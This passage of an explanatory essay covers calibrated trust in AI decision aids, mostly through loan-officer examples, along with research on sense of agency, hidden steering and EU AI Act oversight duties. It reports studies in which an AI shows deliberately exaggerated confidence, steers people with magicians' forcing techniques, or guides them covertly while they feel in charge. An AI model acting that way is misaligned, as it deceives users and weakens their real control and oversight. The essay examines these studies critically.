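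Making people less trusting may not make them more careful. Lee and See cite a study in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53% of its failures, while low scorers noticed 19%. They suggest one possible explanation, that trusting people adjust their trust better, but this is a guess.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add a condition about what causes trust. They use "contract" to mean what a person trusts the system to do, such as predict correctly, treat groups equally or protect private data. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is warranted if this ability caused the trust.

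Two loan officers may both believe, correctly, that the bank's system is right 80% of the time, the first because of its record and the second because of its well-designed screen. Both have a trust gap of zero, but only the first officer's trust is warranted. If an update reduces the system's accuracy to 60%, the first officer can find out by checking the record, while the second will keep trusting the system because the screen looks the same.

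This suggests measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. On its own, this test has the weakness that Wischnewski and colleagues found in most calibration studies, because trust can move in the right direction and still be far too high. A bank needs to know both how far trust is from the model's reliability and whether trust would change if the reliability did.

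Even when a model's overall accuracy is low, a user can have warranted trust in the pattern of its errors. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is more often right for some groups than for others. Suppose half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and the model is right for 90% of the salaried and 10% of the self-employed. An officer who knew this could follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 90% of the time.

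Some people resist AI for reasons unrelated to its reliability. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments and favours appropriate trust over maximal trust, but adds that people may reject AI on principle, out of concern for agency or dignity. An officer who thinks that every applicant deserves a human judgement may already know how accurate the system is, so better statistics would not resolve the objection.

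### An AI that is right 80% of the time

An officer who correctly believes that the system is right 80% of the time should not necessarily accept its advice 80% of the time. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trust from trusting behaviour, and the 100 loan cases show why the distinction matters.

The officer and the system agree in 59 cases, of which 52 are right. In the other 41, the system is right in 28 and the officer in 13. If the officer follows the system in a randomly chosen share f of the disagreements, then on average

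Correct decisions = 52 + 28f + 13(1 − f) = 65 + 15f

| What the officer does in the 41 disagreements | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 65 |
| Follows the AI at random in 68% | 75.2 |
| Follows the AI at random in 80% | 77 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Follows the AI except on self-employed applicants | 84 |
| Always picks the right side | 93 |

Psychologists call the habit of choosing an option as often as it is right "probability matching". Here it results in three fewer correct decisions than always following the AI. In disagreements, the AI is right in 28 of 41 cases, or 68%, rather than 80%. Following it in only 68% of them is even worse, because it means more random overrides, and each one replaces a 68% chance of being right with a 32% chance.

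An override improves the expected score only if the person is more likely than not to be right in that case. User A overrode the AI 13 times and was right in 5 cases, while User B overrode it 21 times and was right in 9. Each scored 77, three fewer than the 80 they would have scored by accepting all the advice. B was much better than A at telling right advice from wrong, but still not good enough for the overrides to raise the score.

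If the system is right 80% of the time and an officer's unaided answers are right 65% of the time, an officer who cannot tell which recommendations are wrong should follow all of them. Schoeffer and colleagues would call this over-reliance, because the officer agrees with the AI more often than it is right. Supporters of more trust are correct that the officer should follow every recommendation, but the officer can decide to do so by knowing the two accuracy rates, without overestimating the system.

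Overestimating the AI's accuracy does harm when the officer could do better by overriding it in some cases. The officer is right in 12 of the 20 disagreements about self-employed applicants, so overriding the AI in those 20 cases raises the score to 84. An officer who believes the AI is right 95% of the time for all kinds of applicants has little reason to look for a group where overriding it would help.

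### When one mistake costs more than another

The scores above count every mistake equally, which a bank would not do. Call it a false alarm if the officer refuses someone who would have repaid, and a miss if the officer lends to someone who defaults. If p is the probability of default, then

Expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Expected cost of lending = p × cost of a miss

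Refusing is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the officer should refuse any application with more than a 10% risk of default.

Suppose 100 applications each have a 20% risk of default. A system that predicts the most likely outcome for each, repayment, will be right 80 times. Lending to all of them produces 20 misses, which cost 180. Refusing all of them produces 80 false alarms, which cost 80. The bank therefore loses less by refusing everyone, even though it is wrong about 80 people instead of 20.

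An officer could therefore trust the system's prediction as much as its reliability warrants and still be right to act against it. A researcher who scored decisions by accuracy would count that decision as under-reliance.

Calibrated confidence is useful here because the rule requires a true probability, but it doesn't determine the costs, which people may disagree about. Applicants bear much of the harm of a wrongful refusal. If the bank counted that harm and put the cost of a false alarm at 3, the threshold would rise to 3/12, or 25%, and the same 100 people would get their loans.

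### How calibrated confidence can mislead

The threshold rule assumes that the officer knows the probability. In practice, the officer has to combine the probability the system displays with their own impression of the applicant. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that this can go wrong even if the system's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

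They assume that if the person and the AI both become more confident that an applicant will repay, the person never becomes less willing to lend, and they call a decision rule with this property monotone. They prove that in infinitely many situations every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and applicants who inspire more confidence in the person are at least as likely to repay.

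Here is an invented example with 400 applications, 100 in each combination. The table gives the number who would repay.

| | Officer doubtful | Officer confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a 40% chance of repayment | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| AI gives a 60% chance of repayment | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Total | 90 of 200 (45%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 200 of 400 |

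The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the loan officer's confidence weakly predicts repayment. But when both the AI and the officer consider repayment likely, only 40% of applicants repay. Perhaps both give high ratings to polished applications, some of which hide large debts.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should lend when exactly one of the two is optimistic, which gives 90 + 70 + 80 + 60 = 300 correct decisions. But this rule isn't monotone, because the officer refuses applicants when both are optimistic. The best monotone rule is to lend when at least one is optimistic, which gives 280 correct decisions.

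The problem arises because the AI is calibrated on average over all the officer's impressions. Its 60% is correct for the whole row, but the true figure is 80% when the officer is doubtful and 40% when the officer is confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can persist even if the AI gives the true probability based on all its information, because the person may know things the AI does not.

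They describe monotone behaviour as rational, but a rational officer who had seen the table would not behave that way, and neither would the hypothetical rational user of Guo and colleagues. The theorem seems more useful as a warning about what officers can discover on their own, since few would guess that they should be most suspicious when they and the system both like an applicant.

The repair is to make the AI's confidence fit the person's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the two aligned if the true probability never falls when neither confidence falls. The alignment error is the largest violation:

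Alignment error = largest drop in the true probability when neither the person's nor the AI's confidence goes down

In the table, the error is 40 percentage points, the drop from 80% to 40% in the second row. If the error is zero, some monotone rule is as good as any rule based on the two confidences. If it is small, the best monotone rule can lose only a correspondingly small amount.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would show a doubtful officer 10% or 80%, and a confident officer 70% or 40%. The officer could then lend whenever the figure was above 50% and get all 300 right.

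This takes extra work, because the officer must judge every case and report their confidence before the system displays its own figure. The bank also needs enough past decisions to calibrate each level, and would have to repeat the calibration if officers' judgement changed.

### Does alignment improve people's decisions?

The theorem shows that misalignment can cause a loss but not how much people lose in practice. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 people and a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. They won a point for a correct guess and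 lost a point for a wrong one, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied the alignment by controlling which cards each group saw. The alignment error was 0.06 in the group that saw an unbiased sample, 0.10 in the group whose sample exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's estimate, and 0.20 in the group whose sample was biased the other way.

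When participants' first guess was not the best one for the pile, they switched to the best guess more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the third, by at least 15 percentage points. This large effect may have a simpler cause than alignment. In the third group, the biased sample could push people towards the same wrong colour that the AI tended to guess. The AI then had fewer chances to correct them, and its guesses did differ from theirs less often.

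A fourth group provides a fairer test. Its cards were chosen in the same way as the third group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI with data from 302 other players. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. The share of best final guesses rose by only about 2 percentage points, whether the first guess had been right or wrong, and the evidence for improvement after a wrong first guess was weak. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer recalibration with more data.

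Alignment could also help people learn when to follow an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses this as a learning problem. Suppose an officer has 4 levels of confidence and the AI can display 100 percentages. Without alignment, the officer may need to learn what to do in each of 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, each of the officer's 4 levels has a single cut-off, and the officer should lend if the AI's figure is above it. The costs of the two kinds of mistake determine the cut-off, as in the threshold rule above.

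The researchers measure learning by regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with always using the best rule. If H is the number of levels of human confidence and B the number of levels of AI confidence, then

Without alignment, in the worst case: regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T)

With perfect alignment: regret grows at most in proportion to √(H × T × log T)

The second expression doesn't contain B, so a more finely graded display no longer makes the rule harder to learn. In tests on data from two earlier experiments with people, an algorithm that assumed alignment could do better than one that did not, even though the alignment was imperfect.

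The learner in these proofs is an algorithm that finds out the right answer after every decision. Loan officers don't get that feedback, and participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues ignored an assistant's track record when they had no feedback. An aligned display alone might therefore not teach officers much.

### Better decisions from exaggerated confidence

Alignment adjusts the displayed confidence to what a person knows. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, adjusted the displayed confidence to how people respond to advice. Their participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The "AI" advice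 was the average answer of earlier participants.

In a first round, people moved their mark only about half the time. The researchers trained a model on these responses to predict when people would move it and how far. They then searched for the display that would make final answers most accurate, using the formula

Displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αL + β))

where L = ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) and c is the AI's original confidence in its answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, 50% becomes 73% and 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer never changes.

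According to the model, the best display exaggerated the AI's confidence. The researchers tested it on 50 new participants per task in the United States, randomly assigning each to the original or the exaggerated version. Final accuracy was higher with the exaggerated version in nearly every task. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, it was higher by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. These individual figures are rough because each condition had only about 25 people, but the improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

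Exaggeration worked on tasks where people had good reason to follow the advice more, since the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. In simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate, so with poor enough advice it would probably become a loss. Li and colleagues found that overstating an AI's confidence by ten points removed much of the benefit people got from its advice. The two results suggest that no fixed amount of exaggeration is safe for every task.

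The largest gain may also have arisen because the exaggerated display partly corrected an understatement of the advice's accuracy. In the first round, the researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. They may have given the same figure in the later painting task, where the advice was 90% accurate.

An obvious objection is that the display is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and they do not recommend the method for practical use. They offer a partial defence: people are not good at intuitive probability, so someone who reads "70%" may not understand what it implies, and a higher number might work as a nudge. If the exaggerated figure left people with an accurate belief, this objection would be weaker. But people differ, and anyone who took the figure literally would believe something false.

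The false figure can also cause mistakes in decisions it was not designed for. In the earlier example, the application has a 20% risk of default, and the bank should refuse above 10%. With α = 1 and β = 1, the system would display a 92% chance of repayment, which implies a risk of 8%. The officer would lend, and the bank's expected cost would be 1.8 instead of 0.8.

A bank can get much of the same benefit honestly by telling officers that the system does better than they do on salaried applicants, and instructing them to follow it in those cases unless they have specific evidence against it. This changes what officers do without changing the probabilities they see. It also avoids the risk that officers discover the exaggeration and begin to discount every figure, an adaptation that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study.

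### Decisions with no known right answer

Calibrating trust requires someone to eventually find out whether the advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers now apply calibration to many decisions where nobody can find this out.

They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right and the hiker's trust in it was accurate, but we learn little from this about whether the hiker decided well. Waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker might all have been better than choosing either path.

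Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the options and possible outcomes and can know or discover the probabilities, which they cannot do in a large world. Predicting whether a borrower will default within five years is close to a small-world problem. Deciding whether to offer a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor or help the applicant rewrite the business plan is much less so, because someone has to think of these options and decide what the bank is trying to achieve.

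Calibration also needs a stable standard, and an AI may change that standard by changing what its user wants. Someone who asks a chatbot which house to buy may change their mind about what makes a good house. If they then praise the advice, their praise partly reflects preferences that the chatbot helped to create.

Defenders of calibration can reply that it only needs a better formal definition, such as the one Guo and colleagues base on a rational user. Benk and Sokol answer that this definition works only after someone has settled the options, the goals and the value of each outcome. They think settling these is often the hard part of the decision.

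The reply answers the hiker example better than they admit. The hiker relied on advice about distance to make a decision about safety. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the tool was trustworthy for a different contract from the one the hiker needed. A formal analysis that included the cost of an injury would have shown this mismatch, but only if someone had first thought of the storm. The formal definition is therefore much more useful for studying well-specified choices, such as predicting default, than for studying people who use a chatbot to work out what their choices are.

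Benk and Sokol would judge the decision process by asking whether the person framed the decision in a way that reflected their goals and whether they chose a suitable strategy. Following an AI is only one possible strategy. They do not offer a finished measure to replace calibration, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after the injury, even if the process was sound.

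### Reliability changes with the model and the task

Even where right answers exist, the reliability that trust should match can change without any visible sign. According to IT之家, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models. Replacing the model at a hospital could therefore change how often the system is right while doctors continue to use the same screen.

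The case for following the system also depends on how good people are at the task. On ordinary emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, almost the same as on the difficult ones. That was about 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy, which puts the doctors at around 47%, compared with 36% on the difficult cases. The system's lead was therefore about 33 percentage points on ordinary cases, down from 47 on difficult ones. A doctor deciding whether to override the system needs to know both its accuracy and doctors' accuracy on that kind of case.

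People don't adjust smoothly to such changes. Lee and See report that people trust a system less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves, while trust holds up better if the system starts well and then declines. This gives a bank another reason not to maximize trust at the start. If a later update made the system worse, officers would be slow to notice, and those persuaded by an attractive screen would have no evidence of their own to check. After each update, the bank should measure accuracy again for each kind of application and give officers the new figures before they decide on any more loans.

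## Perceived control: how it is measured and how it differs from actual control

A loan officer who knows where the bank's system fails can use that knowledge only if an override changes the decision. If the officer expects a supervisor to reverse every override, they may stop entering them. A colleague may feel fully in charge even though the bank's software discards their overrides. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure perceived control separately from actual control.

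### The feeling, the judgement and the power

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, distinguish two forms of it. The feeling of agency is the background sense of "I did that" that comes with an action such as flicking a switch. People mostly notice it when something goes wrong. The judgement of agency is the conclusion they reach afterwards about who or what caused a result. An officer might have little feeling of agency when clicking "refuse" for the fortieth time that day, but later conclude that the refusal was their own doing.

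Both forms of agency can differ from a person's actual control. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, even though the odds are the same.

People can also control one part of a decision and not another. In *Forced Yet Free*, Toida (2026) separates agency over the decision, the bodily action and the outcome. An officer who clicks "approve" on a manager's orders controls the action but not the decision. If an officer decides freely but the entry never reaches the lending system, they control the decision and the action but not the outcome.

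### Asking people

Researchers usually measure the judgement of agency with a rating scale. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked people who had steered a robot arm to rate four statements, including "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". They reversed the scores for the one negative statement, that the arm had not moved as the person intended. Other studies use a single question. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, asked people on a seven-point scale whether they had the initiative when working with a software agent.

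A single question about control leaves people to decide what "control" means. Toida points out that "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided" are different claims, even if people who agree with one often agree with the others. A bank could ask its officers about all three, and also ask whether what they entered determined what happened to the applicant.

Ratings of perceived control also depend on the outcome. Toida cites an experiment in which people's sense of agency changed when they learned whether they had succeeded or failed, although their actions had been nearly identical. If a bank asks a loan officer about control after the borrower has defaulted, the officer may remember having had less of it.

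### Intentional binding, with an example in milliseconds

To measure the feeling of agency without asking about it, researchers use an illusion of time. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that when people deliberately do something that causes a result, they experience the action and the result as closer together than they were. Haggard called this intentional binding. The measure is

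Binding = actual interval − interval the person experienced

*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) describes an experiment in which 19 people caused a beep by pressing a button or tapping their own arm. The beep always came 250 milliseconds later.

| | Actual interval | Experienced interval | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 250 ms | 207 ms | 43 ms |
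| Tap on the arm | 250 ms | 141 ms | 109 ms |

Coyle concludes that people felt more agency when they tapped their arm. An arm tap also produces a second sensation, on the arm itself, which might affect the sense of time in ways unrelated to agency.

Researchers measure the interval people experienced in two main ways. With the Libet clock, the person watches a hand sweep around a dial and reports where it pointed at the moment of the press or the beep. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials in which the press or the beep occurs alone. Suppose the beep follows the press by 250 ms, and someone places the press 15 ms too late and the beep 28 ms too early. The experienced interval is then 250 − 15 − 28 = 207 ms, and the binding is 43 ms. This method shows how much the perceived time of each event shifted, but it takes many trials and the person has to keep watching the dial,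 which is difficult during a complex visual task.

With interval estimation, the person says how long the gap between the action and its result seemed. In the experiments by Didion and colleagues, people chose an answer between 50 and 1,000 ms, in steps of 50. The method is quicker and leaves the eyes free, but it measures only the total gap, so researchers can't tell whether the perceived time of the action or of the result shifted.

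### Does binding measure agency at all?

Coyle wrote in 2013 that a scientific consensus supported binding as a robust measure of agency. Toida, who reviewed later work, is more doubtful. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that people also experience a shortened interval when a mechanical cause produces the result. Studies in 2019 and 2024 found that binding was not always stronger for voluntary actions than for passive movements, in which something else moves the person's body.

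One explanation is that the brain perceives two events as closer together in time when it infers that they have a common cause. Binding would then reflect a belief about causation, which is only part of control. Someone who bumps a key by accident knows they caused the letter to appear on the screen, but they did not choose to type it.

The evidence on whether choice affects binding is mixed. In one experiment that Toida cites, binding changed with the number of actions people could choose from. In another, letting people choose their action changed their ratings of agency but not binding.

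Even if binding measured the feeling of agency perfectly, it would be of little use for studying loan decisions. It occurs over fractions of a second, while a loan officer may read a file for ten minutes and wait years for the result. It also concerns the link between an action and its effect, so it cannot show whether the choice came from the officer or the system.

### Giving instructions to a computer

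Didion and colleagues tested both forms of agency in a game and analysed data from 47 people. Participants pressed a key, the computer announced "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In one condition participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

People mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and that they had not when the computer had chosen it, whether they won or lost points. The binding measure did not differ between the two conditions, so only the ratings followed people's actual control over the direction. Participants seem to have judged whether they had chosen the direction, although the question was about causing the character to move, which every press of the space bar did.

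Didion and colleagues also conclude that people felt agency over the computer's announcement but not over the character's movement. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. Before testing for binding, the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of interval length, then analysed the remaining errors. These normally average about zero over the whole data set, so if the average for one interval is below zero, the average for the other has to be above it. The averages were −42 ms for the interval between key press and announcement and +31 ms for the interval between announcement and movement. Binding was therefore weaker in the second interval, but it was not necessarily absent. The researchers do report a similar pattern in the uncorrected errors from their first experiment. The second interval also began with the computer's voice instead of the person's own action, which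 could affect how long it seemed.

They recommend that designers who want people to take responsibility make them stop and reflect, because the immediate feeling may not extend to the final result. A bank, for example, might ask the officer to confirm "I am refusing this applicant" instead of "Accept recommendation?". The experiment did not test such a prompt, and its outcome, a ghost winning ten points, is very different from a refused loan.

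### Free choices that somebody else steered

Stage magicians have a set of techniques called forcing, which lead a spectator to a particular card while the spectator feels free. Toida's paper reports no new experiment, but it sorts these techniques by what the magician interferes with:

- In the position force, the magician places one card where people are most likely to take it. The spectator could take another, but the odds have changed.
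- In the criss-cross force, the spectator cuts the deck anywhere they like, but the place of the cut has no effect on which card the magician reveals.
- In equivoque, the spectator picks out an object, and the magician then decides whether this means keeping it or discarding it, whichever leads to the planned result.

In experiments with the last two techniques, many people reported a sense of control or free choice. All three techniques have plausible counterparts at a bank, where a screen can preselect "refuse", software can ignore the officer's entry, or the bank can ask an officer to flag an application before it decides what the flag means.

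An officer can still change a preselected answer, but has no control over the outcome if the software ignores what they enter. Toida also notes that options always have some position and order, so influence alone doesn't prove that a choice was not the person's own. But a strong sense of having chosen is no evidence that the influence was legitimate, since the influence may only have been hard to notice.

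An AI can also steer people this way. Toida cites a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues in which an AI used forcing techniques in conversation to lead people to a target set in advance, and they still reported fairly high agency.

Nakahashi and Yamada compared open and hidden guidance. Their participants played a game in which a person and a software agent had to trap one of two moving objects from both sides, and it was hard for the person to see which one they could catch. One version of the agent followed the person's lead, another openly indicated the better target, and a third gave hidden guidance by moving in a way that let the person infer the better target. Among 97 people, hidden guidance led to the better target about as often as open guidance, and both did much better than the agent that only followed. But people reported more initiative with hidden guidance than with open guidance.

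People could ignore the guidance in both versions, so they had the same actual control, and they followed it about equally often. They felt less initiative in the open version, though its slightly more crowded screen may have contributed. A designer who chose the version in which people reported more initiative would therefore choose the one whose influence was harder to notice.

### A measure taken during the task

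Ratings and binding both interrupt people or come too late to correct a problem. Collier and colleagues looked for something a machine could calculate while a person was using it. In their experiment, 24 people guided a robot arm towards objects with a joystick while the robot calculated its own path. The system blended the two commands:

Executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

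At α = 0 the person steers alone. At α = 1 the robot chooses the direction, although the arm still moves only while the person pushes the joystick.

The proposed measure is the disagreement angle, the angle between the direction the person pushed and the direction the arm moved. Suppose the person pushes straight ahead and the robot's command is to go right at the same speed. The arm then moves 18° to the right of the person's push when α = 0.25, 45° when α = 0.5, and 72° when α = 0.75.

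People's ratings of agency fell as α rose, and the larger angles mostly occurred in trials with low ratings. The arm also took shorter paths when the robot contributed more. Across all trials, higher agency ratings were correlated with longer paths (0.52), so the help that improved performance tended to reduce the sense of control. In some trials with a lot of help, though, the path was short and the agency rating was neutral or better.

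Like the agreement rate, the angle cannot detect a loss of actual control when the person and the robot agree. If the person pushes the joystick in exactly the direction the robot would take, the angle is zero at every value of α, including α = 1, where the joystick no longer affects the direction. The angle measures how often the robot visibly departs from the person's input, which may explain the feeling of lost control quite well.

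Computer assistance can reduce or increase people's sense of agency. In an experiment that Coyle describes, the computer pulled the mouse pointer towards its target, and people's sense of agency fell only once the help became strong. Collier and colleagues cite other studies in which automation increased the sense of agency. In one, by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, people took credit for improvements that came from the assistance, even though they knew they were being assisted.

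### Overrides, edits and a little room to adjust

Behaviour can also give clues about control. A bank can count how often officers override the system, how much they edit drafted letters or how often they change a setting. But a low count is hard to interpret, because the officer may agree with the system, may not have looked, or may have given up. In a later part of the robot study, people could change α with a dial at any time. In two-thirds of the trials they did not change the setting after the trial began, and in about half of all trials the average setting was at or near the default of 0.5. They may have been happy with the starting setting, or they may have found the dial too much trouble to use while steering.

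*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports the best-known experiments on letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Participants forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could rely on their own judgement or commit to a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the second study, with 816 people, the researchers varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose it.

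| Adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting forecasts by 2 percentiles could reduce their average error by at most 2 percentiles, from 17.5 to 15.5. Yet nearly as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate on average, mainly because more of them used the model.

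In a third study, the researchers assigned people to a method instead of letting them choose. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them unchanged, and those who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely. When participants could choose a method for the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

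Dietvorst and colleagues interpret this as a desire for some control, but not for more control. But they measured choices and satisfaction and did not ask people how much control they felt. The smallest limit they tested was 2 percentiles, so the effect may disappear below that.

This is an honest way for a bank to get staff to use a good model, since people knew the limit before they agreed to it. But it also suggests that acceptance or satisfaction is poor evidence of oversight. If officers can move a credit score by only two points, and scores are usually twenty points from the loan cut-off, they may be satisfied even though they can change very few loan decisions.

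### Messages that people send and then regret

Users of a general chat assistant, by contrast, have nearly complete actual control, because they can rewrite or ignore whatever it drafts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people nevertheless end up acting against their own values. They used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work.

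They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. For actions, they rated how far a person handed over choices that involve their values. In the clearest cases, people asked what to say to a partner or relative, received a complete script and appeared to send it unchanged, then came back for the next one.

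Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Some users who had sent a drafted message wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. The true rate is probably higher, because the method can only detect regret that people express in the same conversation. However, the classifiers also make mistakes, and although their ratings were within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, the scale has only four levels.

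Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, while those with signs of regretted actions received a much lower share. A thumbs up expresses satisfaction, not a sense of control, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a less directive answer. Still, a company that relied on immediate ratings would tend to count the conversations with disempowerment potential as successes.

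Sharma and colleagues state that deferring to somebody isn't in itself disempowering. A person who asks for a polite refusal and gets the one they wanted has saved time. In the cases people regretted, they could have changed the message but did not make it their own. A record of who could have changed the decision would not show this.

### Pairing felt control with measured effect

A high control rating is reassuring only if it is accurate. An officer who feels in charge has little reason to report an override that doesn't work, ask for more time or look for signs of steering, and may accept blame for a decision they could not have changed. A bank that sees only the ratings would miss these problems.

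It could instead record, beside each officer's rating, how much the officer's input changed:

Effect of input = final decisions that differ from what the system would have decided alone ÷ all decisions

User A overrode the system in 13 of 100 cases and User B in 21, so their effects are 13% and 21% if every override stands. A smaller effect does not prove that A had less power, because A may simply have agreed more often. Power needs a second figure:

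Override success = overrides that stand in the final decision ÷ overrides entered

Suppose compliance software restores the system's answer in 14 of B's 21 overrides without telling B. B's override success is 7/21, or 33%, and the effect of B's input is 7%. If the bank asks B how many of the last 100 decisions would have been different without B's input, and B says 20, B overestimates the effect by 13 percentage points. The bank can calculate this error because the question has a correct answer, unlike "Did you feel in control?"

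| | Overrides usually stand | Overrides usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer feels in control** | The feeling fits the officer's power | The officer may take the blame for the system's decisions |
| **Officer does not feel in control** | The officer may give up on overrides that would work | The feeling is accurate, and reassurance would make it false |

These figures cannot detect steering, because an officer whom the screen has steered towards the system's answer does not record an override. To detect it, the bank could show the same test applications to two randomly chosen groups of officers, with "approve" preselected for one group and "refuse" for the other. If the approval rate is 60% in the first group and 45% in the second, the preselection has shifted it by 15 percentage points. The bank could then compare this shift with the share of officers who say the screen influenced them.

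A person can also have a large effect without making good decisions. The user who never opened a file and overrode five recommendations at random had an effect of 5%, and could have increased it by guessing more often. Researchers therefore have to interpret control together with reliance level and the quality of the person's choices.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal matter. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk AI systems must allow for human oversight. The text that the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal reproduce lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

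- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

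The first three items concern the knowledge a person needs to exercise control, and the last two concern actual control. The list does not require overseers to feel in control, so officers' survey reports of feeling in control would be weak evidence of compliance. Override success is closer to what the article describes than those reports are.

The item on automation bias is the hardest to test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers, the companies that supply the systems, and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn officers about over-reliance, but the bank decides how much time they have for each application. Awareness alone may also achieve little, since the people whom Li and colleagues warned about an AI's misstated confidence did not make better decisions overall.

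These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A bank therefore has about a year to find out whether its officers' overrides work. It could enter overrides on test applications, check whether each one reaches the final record, and time how long an officer needs to find a planted error.

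## Ethical awareness: whether people still notice the moral side of a decision

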